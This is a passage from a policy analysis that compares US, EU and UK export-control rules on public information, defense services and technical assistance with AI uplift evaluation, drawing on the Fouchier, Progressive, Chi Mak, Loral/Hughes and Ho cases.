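The ITAR uses the term "public domain", which the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34 Public domain* (2022) defines more narrowly than the EAR defines "published". The information must be published and generally accessible through one of eight listed routes, such as bookshops, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States. The list does not mention websites, but it includes unlimited distribution in any form, provided the responsible government agency has approved it first. On a literal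 reading, a technical file that someone posted online without approval could be "published" under the EAR and still not be in the public domain under the ITAR.

The European Union's definition of "in the public domain", reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2004)339* (2004), is close to the EAR's. The information must be available without restrictions on further dissemination, and copyright does not count as a restriction.

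The rules differ more on research not yet published. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2025) excludes results of basic or applied research that the researchers intend and are free to publish. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own proprietary information or briefly delays publication to protect a patent, but it ends if the researchers or their company decide to keep the results private. It also does not cover controlled information that researchers receive for the work. The ITAR exclusion covers basic and applied research too, but only at accredited US institutions of higher learning. The EU exempts only "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles or observable facts and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective".

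| | EAR | ITAR | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public information | Available without restrictions on further dissemination | Published and accessible through a listed route | Available without restrictions on further dissemination |
| Research | Basic or applied, if intended for publication | Basic or applied, at accredited US institutions, if ordinarily published | Basic only |
| Manuscript sent to a journal | Counts as published if the author intends publication | No separate provision | No separate provision |

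Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* lists further EAR exclusions, including published patents and material taught in courses listed in a university's catalogue. The EU exempts the minimum information necessary for a patent application.

### The Dutch dispute over a bird flu paper

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that his team had produced an H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. He planned to publish the work in the American journal *Science*. That December a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended leaving out crucial details. It withdrew this advice in March 2012 after seeing a revised manuscript, although a third of its members still opposed publication, according to Enemark's *Influenza Virus Research and EU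 Export Regulations* (2017).

The Dutch government then required an export licence. EU rules controlled highly pathogenic bird flu viruses and technology for producing them, and sending the manuscript to the journal would take that technology outside the EU. Enemark calls this the first time anyone in Europe had needed an export permit to submit a manuscript to an international journal. Slides published by UNODA (2021), the United Nations disarmament office, suggest that the government used export law because it saw no other instrument available.

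Fouchier at first planned to publish without a licence. A ministry spokeswoman warned that he could face up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He applied under protest, received the licence on 27 April 2012 and published the paper in June.

Erasmus went to court to establish that the work had never needed the licence. It argued that the work was basic research, because it aimed to understand how the virus might come to spread between mammals, and that the methods were already well known. In September 2013 a district court ruled for the government. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013) reports that the court considered making the virus airborne "a practical goal", which took the work beyond basic research. The court also held that officials should interpret the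 exemptions strictly and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether their work was basic.

The two sides were describing different aims. Almost any experiment has a practical goal in the sense that the researcher is trying to make something happen, even if only to learn a general principle. Very little laboratory work will count as basic if the immediate goal decides the matter, but a researcher with a purely scientific motive could publish almost anything if the ultimate purpose does. The public domain argument was weaker, because familiar methods can still produce an unpublished result.

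An appeals court annulled the judgment in the summer of 2015 without settling either point. It held that the case had no merit because Fouchier had already applied for and received the licence (Arms Control Law, *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015). The 2013 reasoning therefore shows how one court read the exemptions, but a government could not safely rely on it as precedent.

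Under the EAR, the manuscript would probably have been outside control as soon as Fouchier submitted it for publication. The EU definitions have no provision for intended publication, so sending the same paper to a journal could require a licence, even though anyone could read it once it was published. The outcome in the Netherlands also depended on which viruses were on the control list. Fouchier pointed out that the ruling would not affect his work on H7N9, another bird flu virus, because it was not listed.

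Enemark's main criticism is that export law left the government to choose between full publication and censorship. He proposes a permit for "targeted export", which would let scientists share sensitive findings with selected recipients. Dutch ministers had listed publication to a limited group as one of four options in a March 2012 letter to parliament, published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications service.

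### Knowledge that defenders need

Export rules for cybersecurity already allow some targeted sharing. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added controls on tools for delivering "intrusion software" and on the technology for developing such software. Security researchers objected that the technology control could cover an ordinary report of a flaw to a software company in another country.

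In 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that it gets fixed. Cyber incident response means giving the people responsible for handling a security incident the information needed to handle it. BIS adopted both exemptions in a 2021 rule. They cover only technology, so the controlled tools themselves remain controlled.

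Neither exemption requires the information to be public. A company usually wants to keep the report secret until it has fixed the flaw, since an attacker could use the same details. Both exemptions depend on who receives the information and why, so a researcher who sold the details to a buyer with no intention of fixing the flaw could not rely on either.

These rules therefore exempt some information that could provide a great deal of uplift. An evaluator should still count a model's help with finding flaws even if defenders need that help. Their need is a reason to give them access, but that decision is separate from estimating what an attacker could do with the same help.

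### The Progressive case

The best-known US dispute about assembling scattered facts arose under atomic energy law. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check the technical accuracy of an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The department concluded that much of the article was Restricted Data, a legal category of nuclear secrets, and asked the magazine to remove those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin temporarily barred the magazine from publishing those parts.

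The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on certain nuclear materials, unless the government has declassified them or removed them from the category. Unlike the EAR and the ITAR, the Act has no general exclusion for public information. Public availability still mattered, because the government had to show that the defendants had reason to believe that publication would injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. The defendants argued that publication could do neither, since any diligent person could find the information.

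The government replied that it could restrict even public information if it became dangerous once "drawn together, synthesized and collated". The court did not have to decide whether that alone justified a restriction, because it found no public source for some vital concepts in the article.

Judge Warren nevertheless gave weight to the work of assembling the information. Morland needed enough expertise to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, and he had to ask the right questions or guess correctly. The judge cited the physicist G. I. Taylor as an example of what a skilled person can learn from public material. Taylor calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine.

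The judge thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and talented scientists. But he found that it could help a medium-sized country "move faster" by avoiding dead ends. He noted that French physicists in the late 1930s had left an apparently elementary idea out of an equation, and that nobody in the field noticed for about a year.

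The judge's reasoning closely resembles an argument about uplift. He identified who might benefit, what they would still need, and what they would gain, which was mainly time. But he had no measurement of the time saved and had to rely on written statements from experts who contradicted one another.

The defendants returned to court in June, arguing that the information was already public. Two government reports containing the key concepts had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. Newspapers and magazines had also printed articles on the subject. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin refused to lift the injunction. It held that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, although it could not tell whether foreign scientists or intelligence agents had already obtained them.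 It dismissed the press articles as speculative, and distinguished between specifying the necessary concepts and mentioning many that might or might not matter.

An evaluator would have to treat the library reports differently. If a foreign scientist could have copied them, they were available without the article, whatever their legal status. The court's view of the press articles is easier to apply to AI models. Someone with ten conflicting accounts has to work out which one is right, and may never manage it. A single reliable account can therefore be a real help even if every statement in it has appeared before.

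The government eventually dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November 1979. Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded* notes that independent experts argued that the article contained no secret. No higher court decided whether the government can restrict a collection of facts when each fact can be freely published on its own. According to Mark and Scher (2025) in *Governing AI R&D*, a government that tried to stop people publishing AI research would face a similar constitutional test and would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

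### The classification rule on compilations

The US government has an explicit rule on compilations, but it applies to classified information rather than export controls. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the normal standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. For instance, a ship's fuel order, its crew's leave dates and a port booking might each be harmless but together show when the ship will sail.

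The order applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls. It does not let BIS or DDTC treat a private person's collection of public facts as controlled technology. It affects export control mainly indirectly, because the EAR exclusion for published information covers only unclassified technology, so a classified compilation could not qualify.

Even within government, the rule covers a compilation only if it reveals a new relationship. Officials could not use it to classify a well-organised folder of a thousand obscure papers that revealed no such relationship, even if the folder could save a research team months of work.

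### Chi Mak and mostly public documents

An ITAR prosecution came closer to the problem but did not settle it. Chi Mak was an engineer at a California defence contractor. In October 2005 the government arrested his brother and sister-in-law as they were about to fly to Hong Kong, and found a disc with encrypted files in their luggage. A jury later convicted Mak of attempting to export two documents about technology for Navy ships and submarines. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in *USA v. Chi Mak* (2012).

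The trial judge told jurors to accept that the documents contained information required for defense articles. But the prosecution still had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the information was not in the public domain, and the judge instructed the jury that a document was not technical data if all the information in it was public. Mak argued that the instructions relieved the government of its burden of proof. The Ninth Circuit disagreed because the instructions kept the two parts of the definition separate and made clear that public information could not be technical data.

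Because the instruction says "all", one important non-public fact might keep a long and mostly public document under control. The instruction also suggests that a document made up entirely of public facts is not technical data, however skilfully someone has arranged them. But the government argued that Mak's documents contained non-public information, so the court did not need to consider whether a new combination of public facts is itself new information, and its opinion does not discuss the question.

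### When a model combines public facts

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute, a US legal organisation, argue that the exclusions will not always cover what AI models write. In *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, published by Just Security, they note that the definitions of technology and technical data depend on what information is for, not on who or what produced it. A model trained only on public material could therefore still produce controlled information. Bloomfield and colleagues, including Khawam and Schnabel, make the same argument about biology. The institute has also tested models for such outputs, but the legal argument can be judged separately from those tests.

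The argument that a model can create new information is strongest when the model goes beyond its sources. If it correctly works out a design value that no publication contains, nobody has made that value available to the public, so the wording of both exclusions supports Khawam and Schnabel. A researcher who obtained the value during work intended for publication might be able to rely on the EAR's fundamental research exclusion instead, but an ordinary user asking for private help could not.

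The case is much weaker when the model only collects and organises published facts. Khawam and Schnabel include "synthesizing previously dispersed public information into structured guidance" among the ways of creating controlled information. Neither the EAR nor the ITAR exclusion has a rule that removes protection from a collection whose parts are all public. The jury instruction in Chi Mak points against such a rule, and the classification order, which does contain one, shows that the government can write it explicitly. The Progressive decision gives some support to Khawam and Schnabel's view, but it came from a trial court applying a different statute, and the judge had found that some of the material was not public.

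Many answers would fall between these two examples. A model might compare twelve published methods and correctly say that only one will work. That method is public, but the judgement that it is the one that works may not be. An official could reasonably treat that judgement as new information, while a developer could reasonably reply that any reader chooses between published sources.

Khawam and Schnabel also point out that the ITAR exclusion depends on particular channels, and the text supports them. A developer that trained a model on public websites therefore cannot assume that everything on those sites is in the public domain under the ITAR, even if all of it counts as published under the EAR.

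They add that a private answer to one user is not a publication, even if anyone can use the model. This is right, but it matters only when the information was not already public. A passage from a library book is still published when a teacher reads it to one student in private, and the same should be true when a model repeats it.

Information outside the exclusions is controlled only if it also meets the other tests for control. A model's new combination of facts about garden sprinklers would be unpublished but would need no licence for nearly all users. In harder cases, a developer would have to find out whether an answer was already public, and Khawam and Schnabel doubt that automated systems can do this reliably. Prosecutors would also have trouble, because under Chi Mak they would have to prove that the answer was not already public.

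### What someone could get elsewhere

California's SB 53 treats public information in a way that is closer to an evaluator's baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that a model outputs if it is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

The reference to form could be read to mean that a model's answer counts even when every fact in it is public, a reading the export exclusions do not clearly allow. A developer can disregard the answer if a textbook contains the same worked explanation. But if the facts are scattered over fifty papers, it would be hard to argue that those papers and one clear answer are substantially similar in form. It is uncertain how courts or regulators would read the phrase.

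Leaving other models out of the comparison also guards against the "boiling frog" problem, because a developer cannot claim that its model adds nothing beyond a competitor's last one.

Export law has a related idea called foreign availability. Under Part 768 of the EAR, it exists when an item of comparable quality is available in fact to a country from a source outside the United States, in quantities large enough to make the US control ineffective. BIS can then remove or change the control, unless the president keeps it for national security reasons. Khawam and Schnabel want the government to consider whether foreign models have comparable abilities before deciding that a US model's outputs are a threat. They acknowledge that the existing provisions cover specific items, which officials assess one at a time, and not models that can produce new information on many subjects.

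The two approaches can give opposite answers. Suppose a US model and a foreign model that anyone can download give the same dangerous explanation, which no website or book contains. The SB 53 exclusion would not apply, because the only other source is a model. Under the reasoning behind foreign availability, however, restricting the US model would achieve little. An evaluator could reach either result by choosing whether to let the comparison group use the foreign model.

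All these rules, like a baseline, discount help that people could have obtained anyway. Foreign availability is the most realistic of them in one respect, because officials have to consider quality, quantity and whether the country can get the item. The EAR exclusion for published information requires much less. A paper in an open library counts as published even if it is in a language the user cannot read, contradicts other papers and uses terms a novice would not think to search for.

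In the trials that gave one group only the internet, participants in that group had to do this finding and sorting themselves. Any advantage that a model gave over them would count as uplift, even if every fact in its answers was online. A legal exclusion applied to each fact separately would put that advantage at zero. An evaluator who finds a public source for each sentence of a model's answer has not established a baseline, because the search is much easier for someone who already has the answer.

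## Deciding when advice counts without a controlled document

An engineer can help a foreign rocket programme without handing over any controlled drawings. After a failed launch, the engineer might use only textbook knowledge to notice that the foreign team's explanation does not fit the data and suggest where else to look. Several sets of rules cover this kind of help directly, whether or not it includes a controlled document.

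### Defense services

Under the ITAR, such help can be a "defense service". The definition in the University of Washington's *Defense Service* covers assisting foreign persons, including by training them, at almost any stage of a defense article's life, from design and testing to repair, use and destruction. It also covers supplying technical data and training foreign military forces. The help can be given in the United States or abroad. eCFR's *Defense service* shows that the same opening words were in force in June 2026.

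State Department officials have used the example of an encyclopedia article to explain why sharing public information can still be a defense service. Simply giving a foreigner the article needs no licence, but an experienced engineer who offers it during a detailed technical discussion may be performing a defense service, because the engineer is using expertise to steer the discussion. Brown University's *Defense Services* similarly warns staff that using public information, including published research, to train or aid a foreign military unit can count as a defense service.

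This avoids the problem of whether a new arrangement of public facts is itself new information. The engineer's selection and guidance are the service.

The advice usually still has to concern something on the Munitions List, so a change to the list can change whether the advice counts as a defense service. In 2026 the State Department removed certain modified aircraft from one paragraph of the list. Helping a foreigner maintain, repair or operate an aircraft that remains in that paragraph is a defense service. A State Department proposal (2024) would cover some intelligence-related help to foreign governments and forces even if the help did not directly relate to any defense article.

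### Two companies and three failed launches

The best-documented disputes over defense services began with Chinese rockets that failed while carrying American satellites. The rockets were on the Munitions List and had a lot in common with missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *China* includes a CIA comparison of 11 categories of technology. Space rockets and long-range missiles used the same technology in six and similar technology in four, and only the warhead was unique to missiles.

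Hughes built the satellites lost in 1992 and 1995. Both times it concluded that the fairing, the cover that protects a satellite during launch, had failed. Its licence for the 1992 launch barred any technical assistance that might help China design or improve its rockets. In 1999 the Cox committee, a House select committee chaired by Christopher Cox, reported that Hughes had nevertheless told Chinese engineers what they needed to know to find and fix the fairing's weaknesses. It also reported that Hughes had helped them correct their models of the stresses on a rocket in flight and had given them practical lessons in investigating a failure.

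In February 1996, a Long March 3B rocket carrying a satellite built by Loral crashed 22 seconds after lift-off. Chinese investigators blamed one part of the guidance system. Insurers would not cover further launches without an outside review, so the Chinese launch company set up an Independent Review Committee and asked a Loral executive, Wah Lim, to chair it. The members included engineers from Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz. They read the Chinese reports, visited factories and questioned the investigators at meetings in Palo Alto and Beijing.

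The reviewers thought the Chinese explanation did not account for all the data the rocket had transmitted. In May 1996 Loral faxed their preliminary report to China without showing it to any US agency. The report named two other places where the fault might be, recommended tests of all three possibilities and gave general advice on quality control. About ten days later, Chinese engineers began testing a possibility they had earlier rejected, and it turned out to be the cause.

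Loral had no licence for the review. At the first meeting, a Loral manager told the reviewers this but said they could discuss anything in the public domain. The State Department considered that guidance wrong, for the reason the encyclopedia example illustrates.

### What the advice was worth

US agencies then had to judge how much the Loral review had helped China, and they reached different conclusions. They were in effect estimating uplift, but they had no second team of engineers working on the same failure without advice to compare with.

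| Assessment | Judgement |
|---|---|
| CIA, June 1996 | The report disclosed no significant missile technology or know-how |
| Defense Department, August 1996 | The review very likely led China to the true cause, with potential for moderate harm |
| State Department, March 1997 | The information could significantly improve the guidance system's production and reliability |
| Defense Technology Security Administration, May 1997 | The help was likely to make Chinese rockets and missiles more reliable |
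| Interagency team, July 1998 | China may have found the cause sooner, and learned about Western methods of diagnosis |

The agencies disagreed partly because they asked different questions. The CIA considered only the preliminary report, and only whether it would help China's ballistic missiles. Engineers can learn which part of a rocket to test next from a report that contains no missile secrets.

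The Defense Department's main evidence was the order of events. The Chinese team had settled on one explanation, the reviewers suggested others, and the team then tested them and changed its mind. This is good evidence that the advice affected what the engineers did next, but not that they would have missed the fault without it. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University, noted that the Chinese had suspected the right part early on. Some of their junior engineers had probably noticed that the official explanation did not fit the data. The critique therefore preferred the interagency team's more cautious conclusion that the review may have saved time. The benefit would be minor if the review saved two weeks, but major if it saved a year or prevented another crash.

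Investigators also compared China's plans before and after the review. In April 1997 Chinese officials presented 44 corrective actions that together addressed every recommendation in the preliminary report. A list from a year earlier, before the reviewers met, expressly matched only two of the 44. The difference is large, but the Chinese had also spent the year doing their own investigation. Many of the actions were improvements to design reviews, testing and quality control, which Johnston and colleagues considered an expected response to a string of failures.

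China's later launch record raises the same difficulty. According to the Congressional Research Service, China had reported 28 successful launches in a row by October 2003. If each launch had an independent 10% chance of failing, a run that long would happen only about 5% of the time. The rockets had probably become quite reliable, but we can't tell from the record how much of that was due to American advice and how much to China's own work.

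Making a rocket more reliable does not necessarily make a missile more reliable. The Cox committee judged that China could adapt the Long March 3B guidance system for a planned road-mobile missile. The interagency team thought this unlikely, and Johnston and colleagues called it overly speculative because a missile carried by road must withstand rougher treatment than a rocket on a launch pad. On the Hughes reviews, the Select Committee found agreement within the government that any improvement would be in reliability, not range or accuracy. The missiles China had deployed did not use fairings, though a future submarine-launched missile might.

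Hughes's advice after the 1992 failure had less effect than its content might suggest. Chinese engineers strengthened the fairing, but not in the way Hughes had recommended. One launch succeeded, and then the 1995 rocket failed in exactly the same way. An assessor who read only the advice would have overestimated the uplift, because the engineers did not fully act on it. Evaluators can make the same mistake if they grade a model's answers without observing what people do with them.

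The interagency team was most concerned that Chinese engineers, by working with the reviewers, had seen how Western companies investigate failures in general and could use the same approach on missiles. Johnston and colleagues, who were sceptical of much of the Cox report, also thought this example of rigorous analysis might be more useful to China than the specific information. The Cox committee's technical expert reached a similar conclusion about Hughes. Most trials of AI models would miss this kind of benefit, because they score the assigned task and do not check whether the participant can later do a different task unaided.

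### What the companies said and what they paid

In May 1998 Loral denied that it had given China missile guidance technology or told the Chinese how to fix the rocket. It said Chinese investigators had found the defective solder joint themselves, which it called a "low-tech" matter, and that the review committee had only agreed with them. That account is hard to reconcile with the committee's report, which questioned the Chinese explanation and named other places where the fault might be. Loral admitted that the committee had sent the report before consulting the State Department, contrary to company policy.

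Hughes relied on official approvals. It claimed that a Defense Department monitor had cleared each disclosure after the 1992 failure, but company records only partly supported this, and the monitor doubted it. In 1995 a Commerce Department official approved the release of Hughes's findings because he assumed that the fairing was part of the satellite. It was part of the rocket, so the State Department had jurisdiction. He later acknowledged the mistake. Hughes also denied having advanced China's missiles.

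Loral settled in January 2002 for $20 million: a $14 million fine and $6 million to improve its compliance. US Customs officials described the fine as the largest any company had paid under the Arms Export Control Act, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Loral arms technology exports lead to $20 million government fine*. Loral announced in *Justice Department Declines Further Action* that prosecutors had ended their investigation of the company.

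Loral neither admitted nor denied the charges, but in the *Consent Agreement Between U.S. Department of State and Space Systems/Loral, Inc*, it accepted that the government can control defense services even if all the information used is in the public domain. This makes the government's position clear, but a company's acceptance of it in a settlement carries less legal weight than a court ruling.

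In December 2002 the State Department brought 123 charges against Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business in 2000. The charges covered both the 1995 and the 1996 reviews, among other matters, and the State Department stressed that it had repeatedly warned against joining failure investigations. Boeing (2003) replied that the events happened under different management, before it owned the business. The companies settled in March 2003 for $32 million, which the State Department broke down as $20 million in cash and $12 million for compliance, including $4 million already spent. Both companies expressed regret for not obtaining licences and acknowledged that helping a launch operator could aid missile development.

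The State Department could bring these charges without settling the argument about reliability, because a company that performs a defense service without a licence breaks the rules even if the foreign customer learns nothing useful. The estimates of harm helped officials decide how seriously to take the cases, and the Defense Department's 1997 assessment led it to recommend referring Loral and Hughes for possible prosecution.

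### Nuclear assistance and the Ho case

The Department of Energy has its own rules on nuclear advice, in part 810 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They implement a section of the Atomic Energy Act that bars people from taking part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material (plutonium and certain kinds of uranium) abroad without authorisation. Part 810 defines technical assistance to include instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting services. It gives general permission for much civil nuclear work with a list of approved countries, but help for China's nuclear industry usually needs specific approval.

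In *United States v. Ho*, prosecutors used the law against someone who had recruited other people to give the advice. In April 2016, a federal grand jury in Tennessee indicted Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a nuclear engineer and US citizen, along with Ho's consulting firm and China General Nuclear Power, a state-owned company. Prosecutors alleged that since 1997 Ho had recruited American nuclear experts and paid them to help the Chinese company with small reactors, fuel assemblies, instruments for monitoring reactor cores and the checking of computer codes. The company allegedly wanted to skip research and development and go straight to final design and manufacture.

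Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017 to conspiring to take part in producing special nuclear material abroad without authorisation. That August a judge sentenced Ho to two years in prison and a $20,000 fine.

Each expert had supplied only part of what the company wanted. A reviewer who saw only one consultant's work might have seen a small contribution to a civilian power programme, but Ho knew about all the contracts. The conspiracy charge let prosecutors present the recruitment as a single scheme. They did not have to calculate what the separate pieces were worth together, or show that China would use any of the material in weapons.

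An evaluator studying the same pattern would have to look at the person who collects the answers, because a user can split a project among several models or accounts.

Part 810 excludes publicly available information and the results of fundamental research, so it is narrower in this respect than the State Department's reading of "defense service". An American engineer who advised a Chinese designer using only published methods would have a better defence if the design were for a reactor than if it were for a rocket.

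### Ordinary help for a forbidden purpose

Other rules depend much more on what the recipient intends to do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EAR's catch-all controls date from the early 1990s. They apply if the exporter knows that an item, however ordinary, will help someone develop, make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or certain missiles. An exporter who needs no licence to sell a laboratory pump to a dairy may therefore need one to sell it to a weapons plant.

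The EAR also restrict what "US persons" do to support such programmes. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and US companies wherever they are, and anyone in the United States. Support includes shipping goods and providing any service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" the forbidden end use. The rule can apply even when no American goods or controlled information are involved, so a US citizen who teaches a foreign weapons team to use foreign, open-source software could break it.

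"May assist or benefit" is a very low threshold. The help does not have to be necessary, hard to replace or even successful. An evaluator would probably disregard a model's help formatting a spreadsheet, but a US consultant who knowingly formatted the same spreadsheet for a biological weapons programme could be giving illegal support. Read literally, the phrase could also worry people who test whether models can help with weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that good-faith testing should not count, and want BIS to confirm this.

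CSET argues that the restrictions on support raise no prior restraint problem under the First Amendment because they apply to a person's activities, not to the information the person publishes. This argument resembles the court's reasoning in Edler, and it is persuasive if the person works for a particular weapons programme. It is less persuasive if the person only explains something to a stranger, since a rule against explaining is then hard to distinguish from a rule against speech.

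### Knowing, avoiding knowledge and being told

The supplier's knowledge can decide whether ordinary help is illegal. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge to include both positive knowledge and awareness of a "high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them.

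Suppose a company sells a specialised oven to a buyer who has no obvious use for it, and the sales manager tells staff not to ask what it is for. If the oven goes to a missile factory, the manager's instruction could be evidence of knowledge. BIS advises exporters to look for such "red flags" and resolve any they find before going ahead.

The definition is harder to apply to a service with millions of users. A company may be almost certain that some customers have harmful aims without having reason to suspect any particular one. This general awareness is probably not enough by itself, because the definition refers to a particular circumstance. A company that deliberately ignored a warning about one account would be in a much weaker position.

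BIS can remove the uncertainty by telling a company that a transaction could involve a forbidden use or user. Exporters call this an "is informed" notice, and BIS can give it orally or in writing. The company then needs a licence, even if it suspected nothing and the item isn't on a control list. In August 2022 the chip designer Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it to obtain licences before sending two of its most advanced chips to China or Russia. BIS can also inform everyone at once through a regulation, as it did in October 2022 when it restricted US persons' support for making advanced chips in China.

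An "is informed" notice lets BIS act on intelligence that an exporter could not have obtained. Its weakness is that a competitor who has not received a notice may remain free to make the same sale. For an evaluator, the notice shows that the legal status of help can change suddenly without any change in the help or the uplift it gives.

### Technical assistance in European and British law

The European Union's main dual-use law, Regulation 2021/821, defines technical assistance as technical support for developing, making, testing, repairing or maintaining things, or any other technical service. This includes giving advice, training people, or passing on working knowledge and skills, even by telephone.

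The regulation requires authorisation for such help only if it relates to an item intended for a weapon of mass destruction, a missile that could deliver one, or certain military uses. The provider needs authorisation if the authorities have told it that the item may be for such a use. A provider that already knows this has to notify the authorities, who decide whether to require authorisation. The item normally has to be a listed dual-use item, but member states can extend the rule to unlisted items.

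The regulation exempts assistance that consists of transferring public information or basic scientific research. A European consultant who only passes on published material therefore has a protection that an American performing a defense service lacks. It is less clear that the exemption would cover a consultant who used published methods to diagnose a client's failed experiment, because the diagnosis itself would be new.

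Britain's Export Control Order 2008 has a similar end-use control on technical assistance, but it applies to help with "anything" intended for weapons of mass destruction, whether or not it is on a control list. A provider who has grounds to suspect that use also needs a licence, unless reasonable enquiries have satisfied them that the suspicion is unfounded.

The American and EU rules differ in what they require before advice counts.

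| Rule | Must the help concern a listed item? | Does public information escape? | Must there be a forbidden end use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITAR defense services | Usually | No, in the State Department's view | No |
| Part 810 | It must concern specified nuclear activities | Yes | No |
| EAR support by US persons | No | No | Yes |
| EU technical assistance | Usually | Yes | Yes |

None of these rules requires officials to show that the recipient could not have managed alone.

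### The Bucy report's ranking

The idea that teaching can matter more than hardware is an old one in export policy. In 1976 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, usually called the Bucy report after its chairman, J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments. The task force studied industries including jet engines and semiconductors, and concluded that the government should concentrate export controls on design and manufacturing know-how instead of finished products.

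It ranked the ways companies transfer technology by effectiveness. Turnkey factories, which the supplier builds and hands over ready to run, were near the top, along with joint ventures, training, and licences that come with extensive teaching. Engineering documents and consulting were in the middle. Commercial literature, trade exhibitions, and product sales without maintenance information were near the bottom. In general, the more actively the supplier worked with the recipient, the higher the method ranked.

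The ranking influenced the Export Administration Act of 1979, which required the Defense Department to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies, with emphasis on design and manufacturing know-how. But the ranking came from the judgement of experienced people in industry and government, and the task force did not test the methods against one another.

The ranking was also about building up an industry rather than supplying one missing piece. The launch reviews were mainly a few meetings and some reports, so they would fall around the middle of the ranking. Yet they may have helped solve a problem that a much longer course on rocket engineering would not have addressed. An evaluator could learn a lot from the ranking about whether a model could help a country establish a semiconductor industry, but less about whether one answer could rescue a nearly finished project.

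### Research on tacit knowledge

Research on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, supports much of the Bucy report's reasoning. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone. Every group that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who already had a working laser, and even that did not guarantee success.

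Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that designers rely heavily on judgement gained through experience, and that this knowledge could be lost if people stopped designing and testing weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a related argument about biological weapons programmes, which often struggled even when they had money, materials and trained scientists.

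There is also evidence that capable people can make substantial progress without a teacher. In the 1960s, in the Nth Country Experiment, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive from public sources. The laboratory judged their design credible. They did not have to build it, so the experiment provides little evidence about the skills needed for manufacturing. In the 1940s Soviet engineers copied the American B-29 bomber from aircraft that had landed in their territory, so a recipient with a large enough industry can learn a great deal even from a finished product.

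The boundary between tacit and written knowledge can also shift. A movement that is almost impossible to describe in a manual may be easy to show in a video, which may be one reason novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found YouTube so helpful. A model can go further than a video by answering questions and suggesting why an attempt failed, and in that respect it is more like a consultant than a document. But it has only the information the user provides, and a novice may not notice or report a detail that an experienced colleague in the room would easily spot.

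The mixed results for cell culture and cloning in the same trial suggest that the value of advice varies by task, so evaluators have to measure it for each one.

### Intent in law and in tests

Suppose a vaccine company and a weapons programme ask an American consultant the same question about growing bacteria, and the consultant gives both the same answer. If the consultant knows who is asking, answering the weapons programme could be a serious crime, while answering the vaccine company could be legal. A test of the consultant's ability would score both answers the same.

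Evaluators usually settle the question of intent before a test begins. In planning trials like those run by OpenAI and Anthropic, researchers give every participant a harmful goal to pursue only on paper. Automated tests often have no user. These designs are reasonable because researchers cannot recruit real attackers and want to know what would happen if one had access to the model. But the results apply only if an attacker exists, and they do not show how many users have such a goal or whether the developer could recognise them.

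An intent-based rule has the opposite weakness. The Bucy report warned that a buyer's promises about end use offer little protection once the buyer has the know-how, since people can apply what they have learned to a new purpose and the supplier cannot take it back. The Justice Department raised a similar objection to Edler in 1981.

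## What enforcement cases show about proof and harm

People accused of illegal exports often argue that they sent only a fragment, such as test data for a device not yet fitted to an aircraft, or the dimensions of a single engine part. This argument failed in the best-known cases because liability under US law depends on whether the fragment needed a licence, regardless of what the recipient could do with it. Officials have still made claims about harm in most of these cases, but the amount of evidence for those claims varies widely.

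### Data from an unfinished drone project

John Reece Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma (electrically charged gas). In 2004 a small company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, won an Air Force contract to develop plasma actuators, devices that would help steer a small military drone by changing the flow of air over its wings. Roth worked on the project as a consultant. The first phase covered design, and in the second the company was to test the actuators in a wind tunnel and then on a non-military aircraft.

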